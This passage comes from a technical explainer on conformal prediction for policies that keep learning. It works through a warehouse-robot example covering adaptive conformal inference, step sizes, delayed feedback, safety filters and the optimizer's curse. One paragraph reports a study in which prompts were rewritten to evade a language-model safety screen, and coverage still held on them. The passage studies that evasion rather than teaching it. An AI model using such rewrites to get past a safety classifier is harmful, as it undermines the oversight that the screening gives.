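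The quantile in step 2 has to be stricter than usual. To get 90% coverage with 95% probability over the calibration runs, the method takes the 939th smallest distance from 1,000 runs, or the 198th from 200. Fewer than 150 runs can't give a valid radius. In return, the coverage holds for the particular runs the engineer has collected, so it doesn't matter that the same runs also determine the next plan. Each round has a 5% chance of drawing a set of runs for which coverage falls below 90%, and the chance of this happening at least once can grow over many rounds.

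The owner also has to start with a radius known to be safe. If the new radius is so large that no plan satisfies it, the method cannot provide a plan for that round.

### The simulations

In the pedestrian simulation, the predictor was designed to ignore the fact that pedestrians move away from the car. The radius shrank from its cautious starting value to about 0.78 and stayed there, while coverage remained at the 90% target. When the radius was recalibrated after each round without the extra allowance, coverage dropped to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only once the radius had stopped changing. Probably the pedestrian had little reason to deviate under the first, cautious plan, so the measured distances were too small for the bolder plan that followed. Two rules that calibrated only once used a radius of about 0.54, and their coverage was also close to zero.

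The second simulation had a drone flying among five others. A learned controller proposed each movement instead of planning a whole path, and a safety filter changed the movement as little as possible to keep the required distance. This setup is closer to the warehouse, where an engineer might add a filter to a policy that keeps learning. With kappa = 0.6, the radius fell from 8 metres to (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 metres in the first round and to about 1 metre by the fifth. The drone's reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, and coverage stayed above 90%.

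This result is less informative about the allowance itself, because none of the rules tested caused a collision, even those without it. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions in a group with similar policies, so they reacted little when the drone changed its behaviour.

The researchers computed a separate quantile for each of the five drones and used the largest as the radius. This covers each drone with the stated probability but doesn't guarantee that all five stay within the radius at once with that probability. To get that guarantee, the engineer can record the largest of the five errors in each run and take the quantile of those.

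The method is also proven to converge only for kappa below 1/3, which rules out the chosen kappa = 0.6. The limit comes from rounds in which the radius has to grow, where the proof only guarantees that the distance from the final radius is multiplied by at most 2 × kappa/(1 − kappa), or 3 in this case. In rounds where the radius shrinks, the factor is at most 2 × kappa/(1 + kappa), or 0.75, so starting from a very large radius helps. The safety guarantee for each round doesn't depend on convergence.

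Other researchers have used similar loops with weaker guarantees. According to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, an earlier method for robots moving through crowds is safe only after its updates have converged, which may not happen. Mahrous and Di Pietro mention a method for several interacting robots by Binny and Dixit, who don't analyze how much data it needs.

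### Where the sensitivity constant comes from

All three methods rely on a constant that describes how strongly the environment reacts, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is "typically unknown". The constants aren't interchangeable:

| Method | What the constant limits | For each unit of |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Shift in the distribution of losses, measured by how far the losses have to move on average | Change in lambda |
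| Mahrous and Di Pietro | Total variation distance between the distributions of outcomes | Distance between two predictors |
| *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* | Largest change in the other agent's position | Change in the controls |

The value of L also depends on the policy's units. If the policy is a driving speed, an L of 0.5 per kilometre per hour is the same as 1.8 per metre per second. Comparing L with 1 makes sense in the forecasting example because the forecast and the outcome are on the same scale. For a speed limit or a grip force, the engineer would first have to work out how changing the setting affects the next round of training.

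Overestimating the constant keeps the guarantee valid but slows convergence. In the warehouse example without a reaction, lambda comes within 0.05 of its limit in 5 rounds with a tau of 0.5 and in 17 rounds with a tau of 2, and each round needs fresh episodes. Underestimating the constant makes the guarantee invalid, and the robot may already be taking too much risk by the time this is visible in the data.

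An engineer who knows how the environment reacts can sometimes derive the constant L. Mahrous and Di Pietro give the example of a bank that changes its credit cutoff, which affects only people whose scores lie between the old cutoff and the new one. If a loan changes a person's chance of default by at most 0.2, and the density of scores is at most 3, then L is at most 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Li and colleagues obtained their 1.38 in a similar way, by multiplying the share of delinquent applicants by the highest density of their scores, but they had programmed the applicants' reaction themselves.

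The general formula can be useless for the planner over long episodes, because the resulting allowance could easily be wider than the road. Suppose a small difference in the pedestrian's position grows by 10% at each time step. Over 50 steps, the formula multiplies the effect of one step by about 1,160, compared with 50 if the difference didn't grow.

Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend pilot deployments, but a safe pilot gives only a rough estimate of how the robot's breakage rate changes with its share of the loads. Suppose the engineer gives the robot 10% of the loads and then 20%, until it has handled 1,000 at each share. If its breakage rate rises from 35% to 40%, the estimated slope is 0.5, but the data are consistent with a slope of up to about 0.86. Comparing shares of 10% and 40% would lower that limit to about 0.62. At a 40% share, though, the robot would break 20% of all loads, the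 most the owner accepts.

The planning paper suggests a more systematic version, in which the engineer tries a grid of radii and uses the steepest slope between any two of them. If the grid is dense enough, this gives an upper limit with a known confidence, and its chance of error adds to that of the calibration. If each is 5%, the guarantee holds with probability 90% instead of 95%. But the grid has to include small radii that nobody yet knows to be safe, so this is practical mainly in a simulator or on a test track, where the pedestrians may not react as real ones do.

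Each step also provides a check on tau. Before the step, the engineer can calculate the loss that the old episodes predict for the new setting, and afterwards compare it with the loss in the new episodes. In the first round of the warehouse example, the predicted loss is 5.6% and the actual loss is 7.4%, which gives a slope of about 0.09. A slope above tau would prove that tau is too small. But a slope of 0.09 doesn't show that a tau of 0.1 would be enough, because the robot handles only 19% of the loads at that point, and the same change in the packers' habits affects the risk more when the robot handles more loads.

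## Adjusting the prediction threshold after each outcome

The methods so far have needed the probability of each logged action, a limit on how strongly the warehouse reacts, or both. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs neither. After every job, a program checks whether the cost exceeded the bound, then loosens the next bound if it did and tightens it if it didn't. But this method guarantees only long-run coverage, which a rule with useless bounds can also achieve.

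### Ten jobs by hand

The program keeps a working level, which takes the place of alpha when it computes the bound.

1. Set the working level to alpha, here 0.1.
2. Compute the split conformal bound with the working level as the tolerated miss rate. With 99 calibration costs, this is the cost of rank ⌈(1 − level) × 100⌉. If the level is below 0.01, the rank exceeds 99 and the bound is infinite. If the level is above 1, the prediction set is empty.
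3. Run the job and record a miss if the cost is above the bound.
4. Add step size × (alpha − miss) to the level, where miss is 1 or 0, and go back to step 2.

With a step size of 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045 and a hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss. Suppose last night's update made the robot rougher, but the calibration costs still come from the old policy. For simplicity, the finite bounds below are exact quantiles of the old policy's cost distribution, which is exponential with a mean of 10 dollars.

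| Job | Level | Bound | Cost | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 23 | 6 | hit | 0.105 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 23 | 11 | hit | 0.110 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 22 | 31 | miss | 0.065 |
| 4 | 0.065 | 27 | 3 | hit | 0.070 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 27 | 35 | miss | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 37 | 18 | hit | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.030 | 35 | 9 | hit | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.035 | 34 | 40 | miss | −0.010 |
| 9 | −0.010 | infinite | 14 | hit | −0.005 |
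| 10 | −0.005 | infinite | 22 | hit | 0.000 |

The bound stays infinite for jobs 11 and 12. Job 13 has a level of 0.01, so its bound is the largest of the 99 calibration costs.

### Why the guarantee holds whatever the policy does

Every update adds the step size times alpha, and a miss also subtracts the step size. After T jobs, therefore,

misses − alpha × T = (first level − last level) / step size

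In the table, the right-hand side is (0.1 − 0)/0.05 = 2, which equals the robot's three misses minus the one expected at a 10% rate.

When the level is below 0, the bound is infinite, so the next job can't miss and the level rises. When it is above 1, the set is empty, so the next job must miss and the level falls. Each update is smaller than the step size, so the level never goes more than one step below 0 or above 1. With a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the level stays within 0.905 of where it started. The gap between the miss rate and alpha is then at most 0.905/(0.005 × 1,000), or about 0.18, after 1,000 jobs and about 0.018 after 10,000.

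Most of that margin is for having too few misses, which is harmless. For the robot to exceed its target number of misses, the level has to fall, and from 0.1 it can fall by only about 0.1045. The robot can therefore have at most 20.9 more misses than its target, however long it runs. Over 1,000 jobs, it can have at most 120 misses, compared with the 281 that the symmetric bound allows.

This limit applies to the surplus counted from the first job, though. If the robot breaks almost nothing for several months, the level can drift up towards 1, and a bad update can then cause about 200 surplus misses before the bound becomes infinite. An owner who cares only about having too many misses can cap the level, say at 0.2. A cap can only lower the level, so the limit on surplus misses still holds, and the surplus after any quiet period is at most 40. With the cap, the miss rate may stay below 10%.

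The argument doesn't use probability, so it holds whatever the policy does. The script may retrain on the calibration costs, the packers may use less padding, the owner may tie the robot's speed to the bound, and the engineer may refit the damage model after every job. But the program must see every outcome, and when the level is below 0 it must declare every cost plausible, which makes the bound infinite. A bound of 100 dollars can replace the infinite one because no load is worth more, but a bound of 50 dollars would break the proof.

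The guarantee is also weak for short runs. In the active-learning tests by Prinster and colleagues, adaptive conformal inference lost coverage over 70 steps. With alpha = 0.1 and a step size of 0.005, the limit for 70 jobs is 27 misses, while the target is 7.

### Choosing the step size

When the mean cost rises from 10 to 14 dollars, the bound has to rise from 23 to 32. With the old calibration costs, a bound of 32 corresponds to a working level of about 0.04. By the equation above, the number of surplus misses needed to lower the level from 0.1 to 0.04 is 0.06 divided by the step size, which is 12 for a step size of 0.005 and about 1 for 0.05. On average, the first half of the drop takes about 90 jobs with the smaller step and 9 with the larger one.

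When costs are stable, the large step makes the level vary around 0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the bound often moves needlessly between 19 and 30 dollars. With the small step, the standard deviation is about 0.015 and the bound usually stays between 22 and 25 dollars.

Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is smallest when the step size is proportional to the square root of how much the correct level changes from one step to the next, which nobody knows in advance. They chose a step size of 0.005 because it kept the level fairly stable and still let it adapt. In their tests on stock volatility, coverage over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. A fixed level failed badly in some cases, such as Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. They tested twelve stocks and plotted four on which the fixed level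 clearly failed, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve. Stock prices don't react to the bound, so these tests don't cover the case of the packers.

### Several step sizes at once

A policy that changes every few nights needs a large step after an update and a small one the rest of the time. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) run several copies of the method in parallel, each with its own step size. After each outcome, the program computes each copy's loss and shifts weight to the copies with the smallest recent losses. It then draws the next working level at random from the copies in proportion to their weights.

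The loss compares a copy's level with the highest level that would still have covered the cost. In the example, the highest level that covers a cost of 32 dollars is 0.04. A copy at 0.10 missed, and its loss is 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.054. A copy at 0.02 covered the cost with some margin, and its loss is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The program also divides a small share of the total weight equally among all copies, so that a copy that did badly in a quiet month can recover quickly after an update. An earlier method by Zaffran and colleagues gives all past losses similar importance, and can be slow to raise the step size after a sudden change.

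This also guarantees that the total loss over any short period of a given length is close to that of a good choice for that period. The deviation in coverage depends on how fast the correct level changed during the period. However, Gui and colleagues point out that a small loss of this kind does not by itself imply coverage.

### Moving the bound directly

The program can adjust the bound directly, without a working level. It raises the bound by 0.9 times the step size after a miss and lowers it by 0.1 times the step size after a hit. With a step size of 10 dollars, the bound rises by 9 dollars or falls by 1 dollar. For the ten jobs in the table, the bound starts at 23 dollars, misses the same three costs and ends at 43 dollars instead of infinity.

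The proof uses the same sum, now in dollars. If no cost exceeds B and the step size is constant, the gap after T jobs is at most (B + step)/(step × T). The bound never exceeds B by more than one step, so it is always finite, but the engineer has to know B. Because the step is in dollars, the engineer also has to change it if the robot starts to carry more valuable goods.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (2023) adds two terms to this rule. One depends on the total surplus of misses so far, and the other is a forecast of the next score. The forecast could help with a learning policy, because an engineer who knows an update is coming can raise the bound before the first miss.

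### Steps that shrink

With a constant step, the bound never settles, even if the costs are stable. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that when the data are independent draws from one distribution, the bound infinitely often reaches a level that covers nothing and a level that covers everything. In the warehouse these extremes would be rare, and the moderate swings are the practical problem. With a 10-dollar step, falling from 23 dollars to zero without a miss takes 23 hits in a row, which has a probability of about 1.5 in a million.

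Shrinking the step over time, in proportion to one over T to a power slightly above 1/2, solves this. The bound converges to the correct value if the data are stable, and so coverage at each individual job tends to 90%. Long-run coverage still holds on arbitrary data, but the margin shrinks more slowly:

| Rule | Margin after 1,000 jobs | Margin after 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Working level, step 0.005 | 18.1 points | 1.8 points |
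| Working level, step 0.05 | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Direct bound, step 10 dollars | 1.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Direct bound, step 100 dollars / T^0.6 | 12.6 points | 5.0 points |

A shrinking step is a poor fit for a policy that keeps learning. After 10,000 jobs, the last rule in the table has a step of about 40 cents, so raising the bound from 23 to 32 dollars takes about 23 surplus misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues let the engineer reset the step to a large value after a shift, and prove that long-run coverage still holds if the resets become rarer over time and the steps between them don't get too small. Resetting after every nightly update doesn't meet that condition, because the number of resets then grows in proportion to the number of jobs. It would make more sense to keep the step constant while the policy is learning and shrink it once the policy is frozen.

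### Recomputing old errors

Calibration scores can be out of date because the policy that produced the costs may have changed, or because the model that predicts them may have changed. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) addresses changes in the model. Whenever an outcome arrives, the method recomputes the prediction error for every past episode in the window, using a version of the latest model trained without that episode.

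Retraining the model once for each past episode would take far too long, but linear smoothers, whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, have a shortcut. Kernel ridge regression is one example. If the model's prediction of a job's cost is off by 2 dollars, and the job's own cost had a weight of 0.2 in that prediction, the error after training without that job would be 2/(1 − 0.2) = 2.50 dollars. The shortcut doesn't work for neural networks in general.

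The long-run guarantee is the same as for plain adaptive conformal inference, but in Jun and Ohn's experiments the intervals were up to about 30% narrower at close to the target coverage. This would help the robot if the damage model is improving quickly. It would help less when an update makes the robot rougher, because the new model's errors on old jobs still reflect how the old policy handled those jobs.

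### What it costs to enforce the long-run rate

A contract might require the miss rate after T jobs to be within kappa/T^beta of 10%, so a larger beta is stricter. To measure the effect of this requirement on stable data, Gui and colleagues count the jobs where a method's set and the ideal 90% set disagree about whether the cost is covered. The smallest possible count grows like the square root of T if beta is at most 1/2, and like T^beta if beta is larger. The count for adaptive conformal inference with shrinking steps grows like T^((1 + beta)/2), which is always faster.

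For kappa = 2 and 250,000 jobs, ignoring constant factors in the last two columns:

| Beta | Permitted deviation in misses | Best possible disagreement | Shrinking-step method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 12,000 | 500 | 3,200 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 11,200 |
| 0.7 | 83 | 6,000 | 38,800 |

The jump after beta = 1/2 comes from chance, as with the contract for 100 misses plus or minus 2. Over 250,000 jobs, the miss count of a perfect bound has a standard deviation of 150, so it often differs from its expected value by more than a permitted 83, but hardly ever by more than a permitted 1,000.

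The method that achieves the best rate uses the ordinary split conformal bound and keeps a count of surplus misses. If one more miss would violate the coverage requirement, it includes every possible outcome in the prediction set for the next job. If one more hit would violate the requirement, it leaves the set empty. In simulations with 250,000 steps and 500 repetitions, this method had less disagreement than the shrinking-step method at all three values of beta.

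This result is less encouraging for a learning policy, however. If the mean cost has risen from 10 to 14 dollars and the calibration set still consists mostly of old costs, the 23-dollar bound fails in 19% of jobs. Once the permitted surplus is used up, the method can keep the failure rate at 10% only by making about half of its bounds infinite, until enough new costs have entered the calibration set. Gui and colleagues leave open how to keep the sets informative when the distribution drifts.

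### Outcomes that arrive late

If customers find the damage only when they open the crate, the program receives each job's outcome many jobs later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a fixed delay. With a delay of 10 jobs, the outcome of job 1 sets the level for job 11, which sets the level for job 21, and so on. The method therefore splits into ten separate sequences, each of which uses a tenth of the outcomes.

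The usual proof applies to each sequence, and adding the sequences together multiplies the margin by the delay. With a step size of 0.05 and 1,000 jobs, a delay of 10 jobs raises the margin from 1.9 points to 19. The coverage at a single job also depends on how much the correct level moves during the delay. Under a model in which the environment switches between hidden states, the best step size is the square root of twice the level's average movement, so an average movement of 0.00125 gives a best step size of 0.05.

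El Halabi and Brandt suggest comparing the delay with the memory of the error process, which is the time over which past errors help predict future ones. If each error carries over 95% of the previous one, the memory is about 20 jobs, and errors 10 jobs apart still have a correlation of 0.6. If each carries over 60%, the memory is 2 jobs and the correlation at that delay is below 0.01. In their simulations, the ratio of delay to memory predicted performance well for this type of dependence, but less well when the size of the errors came in waves or the process jumped between regimes. The simulated errors did not react to the bound.

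A delay in observing outcomes is more serious for a learning policy if it is longer than the time each version is in use. If the script retrains the policy every night and customers report damage after a week, every adjustment is based on a version that the robot no longer runs.

### Outcomes seen only on request

Sometimes the true label is available only on request. For example, a program that screens prompts for a language model may pass most of them without a human labelling them. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where the program must either give a prediction set or ask for the true label, but never both, so none of its sets are ever checked against the true label.

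Their method asks at random, at a small fixed rate. When it gets a label, it works out how each of several candidate thresholds would have performed, and divides by the rate of asking to make up for the labels it didn't see. The rest of the time it draws a threshold at random, favouring those with the best estimated record. Expected coverage is at least

beta − (2 × √(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where M is the number of thresholds and beta is a target between 0 and 1 that the user sets. A request for a label counts as a miss. With six thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the program asks for a label in 4.6% of rounds, and the allowance is 17 points. To guarantee 90% coverage, the owner would need about 50,000 rounds even with beta at its maximum of 1. At that setting the method has no incentive to keep its sets small.

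In a safety screening test with 14 categories, this method used about 5% of the labels, while adaptive conformal inference used all of them. Adaptive conformal inference gave smaller sets at comparable coverage, but Skalse and colleagues found the gap surprisingly small. Coverage also held up on prompts that people had rewritten to evade the screening, even though the underlying classifier's accuracy fell from 79% to 59% on them.

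The theorem assumes that the whole sequence of cases is fixed in advance. A policy that retrains on the labels the program requests violates this assumption, because the choice of which jobs to inspect then affects later jobs. The proof for adaptive conformal inference doesn't need the assumption, so the owner of a learning policy has a good reason to record every outcome.

### A safety filter that switches policies

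*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses the method to decide when to override a policy. A learned model estimates how safe the situation will be after the task policy's proposed action. If the estimate is high enough, the system takes the action. Otherwise, it follows a backup policy that maximizes the learned safety value.

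After each step, the filter uses the new observation to revise its estimate of the action's safety. The score is the amount by which the first estimate exceeded the revised one, or zero if it didn't. The task policy may act only if the estimated safety is at least the current quantile of these scores plus a small margin. Suppose the margin is 0.10 and the quantile is 0.12. An action with an estimated safety of 0.30 passes, because the minimum is 0.22. If several overestimates raise the quantile to 0.25, the minimum becomes 0.35 and the same action fails. When the working level gets so low that the quantile is infinite, the backup policy takes over.

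In simulated car and navigation tasks, adjusting the threshold after each outcome led to fewer safety violations than a fixed minimum, especially in situations unlike the training data. Huriot and colleagues rightly call the guarantee soft, since it concerns the learned safety value, which may be wrong, and doesn't certify the backup policy.

The long-run violation rate is also a share of all steps, including those under the backup policy. With alpha = 0.1, the filter could let the task policy act once, and if the safety value then fell below the margin, use the backup policy for nine steps. Repeating this pattern would satisfy the long-run limit even though every action by the task policy was a violation. Huriot and colleagues also state the result as a share of the task policy's own steps, but the theorem doesn't support this stronger claim. An owner should therefore count violations separately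 for the steps on which the task policy acted.

### A threshold inside the training loop

*CAS* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a policy while it is learning. The policy is a language model being trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions by alternating between reasoning and searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The score is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the words of its final answer, so less certain answers score higher. The target miss rate is 25%, the step size is 0.005, and the calibration set is a rolling window of up to 2,000 past training iterations.

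An answer whose score is above the threshold counts half as much in the training update, so a lucky guess earns less credit, while a confident wrong answer gets the full penalty. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the system answered an average of 46.4% of questions exactly right across seven datasets, compared with 44.6% and 40.0% for two earlier search agents. The system also changes how many documents each search returns, so these figures don't show how much the threshold contributed.

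Here the bound directly affects the next policy, and the long-run proof still holds. But the threshold only determines how much the model learns from each example, so a 25% miss rate during training doesn't guarantee coverage for the finished agent's answers.

### What failure looks like in the log

The method pushes the average miss rate toward its target, so an owner has to check other figures to find problems. Infinite and empty sets are the easiest sign to spot. The owner should ask for the share of each and the miss rate among the remaining jobs. If 48% of the bounds are infinite and the overall miss rate is 10%, the finite bounds fail 19% of the time. Empty sets usually follow a long period with few misses, during which the level has drifted above 1.

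To see whether misses cluster after updates, the owner can sort jobs by how long after an update they ran. Suppose there are ten updates with 100 jobs after each, and 100 misses in total. If 60 of the misses fall within the first 20 jobs after an update, the miss rate is 30% for those jobs and 5% for the rest. Recovery time, the number of jobs until coverage returns to its target, measures the same problem. If it is close to the number of jobs between updates, coverage has little or no time at its target before the next update.

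El Halabi and Brandt also use the worst-case local coverage error, the largest gap between the miss rate and alpha in any window of, say, 100 consecutive jobs. Over 1,000 jobs, even a perfect 90% bound typically has a window that is 7 or 8 points off by chance, so the error should be compared with that baseline. The week in which every job exceeded the bound would give an error of 90 points.

An oscillating bound can pass all of these checks, since bounds that are too high and too low can cancel out within a short window. The interval score detects the oscillation because it penalizes both width and misses. For an upper bound, the score is the bound plus 1/alpha times the size of any miss, and lower is better. Job 3 in the first table scores 22 + 9/0.1 = 112. On stable costs with a mean of 10 dollars, a steady bound of 23 dollars has an average score of 33, while the everything-or-nothing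 rule averages about 100 with the same 10% miss rate.

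## Correcting for the policy's own choice of actions

A policy can use damage bounds to choose actions, for example by picking the grip with the lowest bound. The robot then tends to choose grips whose bounds are too low. The log also records damage only for the grips the robot used, so it contains little evidence about the others.

### The lowest of ten bounds

Suppose a robot can grip a load in ten ways, each causing 50 dollars of damage on average. The engineer doesn't know this and uses a model to estimate the average for each grip. Each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 dollars. The damage in a single job also varies around its average with a standard deviation of 10 dollars, and all these deviations are independent.

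The gap between the cost and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1 dollars. Adding 1.28 × 14.1 = 18.1 dollars to the estimate gives an upper bound on the cost that holds with 90% probability for any grip picked in advance.

But the robot picks the grip with the lowest bound, which is also the one with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such estimates is 15.4 dollars too low on average, and its error has a standard deviation of 5.9 dollars. The cost itself has a standard deviation of 10 dollars, so the difference between the cost and the estimate has a standard deviation of √(10² + 5.9²) = 11.6 dollars. The bound fails when the cost exceeds the estimate by more than 18.1 dollars, which happens about 40% of the time.

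| Number of grips | How often the lowest bound fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 29% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 52% |
| 100 | 74% |

The failure rate depends on the size of the estimation error relative to the ordinary variation in damage. With ten grips, an estimation error of 3 dollars instead of 10 gives a failure rate of about 19%, and an error of 30 dollars gives about 60%. The failure rate is also higher when all grips have the same true average damage. If the true averages differ between grips by a standard deviation of 10 dollars, the lowest estimate is low partly because that grip really does less damage, and the bound fails about 29% of the time.

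Smith and Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Prinster and colleagues stress that it occurs even when every estimate is right on average. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes the selective winner's curse, which compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true average, from the global one, which compares the same estimate with the true average of the best option. A damage bound must account only for the selective curse, because any damage on the next attempt comes from the grip the robot uses.

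Re-estimating the winner's average on fresh data removes the bias caused by random error. But bias caused by systematic errors in the model remains, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out. Calibrating on observed costs is safer because they don't depend on the model's predictions.

### What a valid bound costs

The engineer has three ways to get a valid bound for the chosen grip. The margins below are for the ten-grip example with a large log.

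| Method | Margin above the estimate | Failure rate | Fewest calibration episodes for a finite bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 90% bound | 18 dollars | 40% | 9 |
| Bounds that hold for all ten grips at once | 33 dollars | 7% | 99 for each grip |
| Calibration on chosen grips only | 30 dollars | 10% | 9 |
| Selection-conditional bound | about 30 dollars on average | 10% | 9 that pass a matching test |

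The simplest version covers all ten grips at once. It allows each grip a miss rate of 1%, so the chance that any of the ten bounds fails is at most 10%. The robot can then choose a grip by any rule, even one the owner changes after seeing the bounds. However, the margin is wide, and the log needs at least 99 episodes of every grip.

The engineer can calibrate on the chosen grips only, by running the selection rule on 99 calibration jobs, recording the cost minus the estimate for the chosen grip in each, and using the 90th smallest difference as the margin. This needs no extra data because the robot observes these costs anyway. The rule and the model must stay the same afterwards. If the margins differ between grips, updating them can also change which grip has the lowest bound, and so which grip the robot chooses. The engineer can avoid this by letting the robot choose with fixed preliminary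 bounds and then issuing a separate bound for the chosen grip.

Adaptive conformal inference reaches a similar margin on its own because it counts misses on the grips the robot used. In this example, the working level has to fall from 10% to about 1.6%. With a step size of 0.005, that takes about 17 surplus misses, and the level has to adjust again if an update changes how the robot chooses grips.

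If the log comes from an older policy, the engineer can reweight it by the action probabilities. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) evaluates a learned policy this way and avoids selection bias by giving the optimizer the test cases' features but not their outcomes. Withholding the outcomes from the optimizer also works for calibration.

**Selection-conditional bounds.** These have the stated coverage among the cases that a selection rule picks, which ordinary per-episode coverage doesn't provide. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, developed a general method for them. Suppose 20 crates are waiting, and the robot takes the five with the lowest predicted damage and leaves the rest to people. The log holds 99 past crates. For each of the five, the engineer does the following:

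1. Swap the chosen crate with a logged crate and apply the selection rule again.
2. If the rule would pick the logged crate in its new position, put that crate in the reference set.
3. Repeat this for every logged crate, and compute the ordinary bound from the reference set alone.

Here the reference set is every logged crate with lower predicted damage than the best crate the robot left behind. It contains about 28 of the 99 crates on average, and with 28 crates the bound is the 27th smallest score. These crates passed the same test as the chosen one, which restores the exchangeability that the selection broke. When the selection rule also uses past costs, the reference set can change with the candidate cost, so the engineer has to repeat the calculation for different candidate costs.

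Treating each job-grip pair as a unit extends the method to the ten grips. With 99 logged jobs whose grips were picked at random, the reference set has 18 jobs on average, but in about 23% of cases it has fewer than nine, which makes the bound infinite. The extension also assumes that errors are independent across grips, as they are in the example. In a real warehouse, a crate of glass would raise all ten predictions together, so calibrating on chosen grips is more robust.

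Jin and Ren tested their method on intensive-care stays, with 3,000 patients for calibration and 2,000 for testing. They selected patients whose preliminary upper bound was below six days, much as a robot chooses actions with a low damage bound. The ordinary intervals covered too few of these patients when the tolerated miss rate was small. The selection-conditional intervals had the right coverage but were longer. Jin and Ren also cite an earlier analysis of drug-screening data, in which more than 30% of seemingly promising prediction sets missed the true outcome, although the nominal miss rate was 1%.

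Selection can make ordinary sets too large as well as too small. In Jin and Ren's drug-screening test, the ordinary sets for the compounds with the highest predicted activity were too large with one nonconformity score and too small with another. Where they were too large, the corrected sets were smaller.

### When the order of past jobs affects the choice

The swap assumes that the selection rule does not depend on the order of the calibration data, but a learning policy's choice usually depends most on the most recent data. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) therefore reorders the whole log and keeps every ordering that would have led to the same decision.

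Suppose the robot accepts a crate only if its predicted damage is below the actual damage on the previous job. Crate A had predicted damage of $5 and actual damage of $4, and crate B had predicted damage of $10 and actual damage of $12. Crate C is next, with predicted damage of $8, and the engineer is testing whether actual damage of $9 is plausible. The robot accepts C because $8 is below the $12 of actual damage on B.

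| Order | Test for the last crate | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 < 12 | yes |
| B, A, C | 8 < 4 | no |
| A, C, B | 10 < 9 | no |
| C, A, B | 10 < 4 | no |
| B, C, A | 5 < 9 | yes |
| C, B, A | 5 < 12 | yes |

Of the three accepted orders, two end with A and one ends with C. So A's score gets a weight of 2/3, C's gets 1/3, and B's gets 0. The engineer keeps a cost of 9 dollars in the prediction set if C's score isn't unusually large under these weights. For longer logs, the engineer can use a random sample of orders, and the coverage guarantee holds for any sample size.

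Earlier online methods allowed only selection rules that depend on past decisions and the current case, and could produce infinite sets. Zheng and Jin report fewer infinite sets on drug-discovery data. Their guarantee allows the selection rule to learn but requires the cases to be exchangeable, so the process that generates the outcomes may not change. The method also uses the outcome of every past case, including those the rule didn't select, but a robot that leaves a crate to a person never observes what would have happened if it had handled the crate itself.

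### Bounds for grips the robot seldom uses

Calibrating on the chosen grips gives no coverage guarantee for the nine grips the robot didn't use. To decide whether to use one of them more often, the owner needs counterfactual coverage for each grip.

Suppose half the loads are towels and half are glass, and the score is the absolute error of the predicted damage. With the fast grip, the error is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 10 dollars for towels and 20 for glass. The robot uses the fast grip on 75% of towels and 25% of glass, so three quarters of the logged fast-grip jobs are towels. In 90% of these jobs, the absolute error is below 21 dollars. If the robot used the fast grip on everything, only 84% of absolute errors would be below 21 dollars, and the threshold for 90% coverage would be about 26 dollars.

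Qiao and colleagues prove that more data doesn't close this gap. Their theorem uses rho, the largest total variation distance between the outcome distributions of two actions in the same situation. They construct a case with two situations and two actions in which any method that tracks each action's logged quantile has an average coverage error of at least a constant times rho, apart from a term for imperfect tracking. This shows that these methods can fail, but not that they fail in every warehouse.

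The coverage error arises because the policy picks actions according to the situation. Using an action rarely causes little error by itself. In a simulation with five actions, the plain adaptive method was off by less than one percentage point for two actions that the policy used only at random, in 5% of rounds each, but by 19 points for an action that it used in half of all rounds. The error can be much larger, as in the test where a nominal 90% set covered only about 42% of an action's outcomes. Coverage on the logged outcomes does not reveal this error. In a related set of simulations, it stayed almost exactly on target while the counterfactual error grew.

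A better score can remove much of the problem. If the engineer divides each error by its correct standard deviation, 10 for towels and 20 for glass, the scores have the same distribution for both loads, so the mix no longer matters. In Qiao and colleagues' tests, this reduced the plain method's error from 28 points to less than 1. With standard deviations estimated from past data, the error was about 1 to 12 points, depending on how good the estimates were.

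### Weighting each miss by its propensity

Qiao and colleagues' main remedy keeps a separate working level for each action and changes what counts as a miss. For every action a, after every job:

weighted miss = 1/propensity if the robot used a and its cost was outside the set for a; otherwise 0

new level = old level + step size × (alpha − weighted miss)

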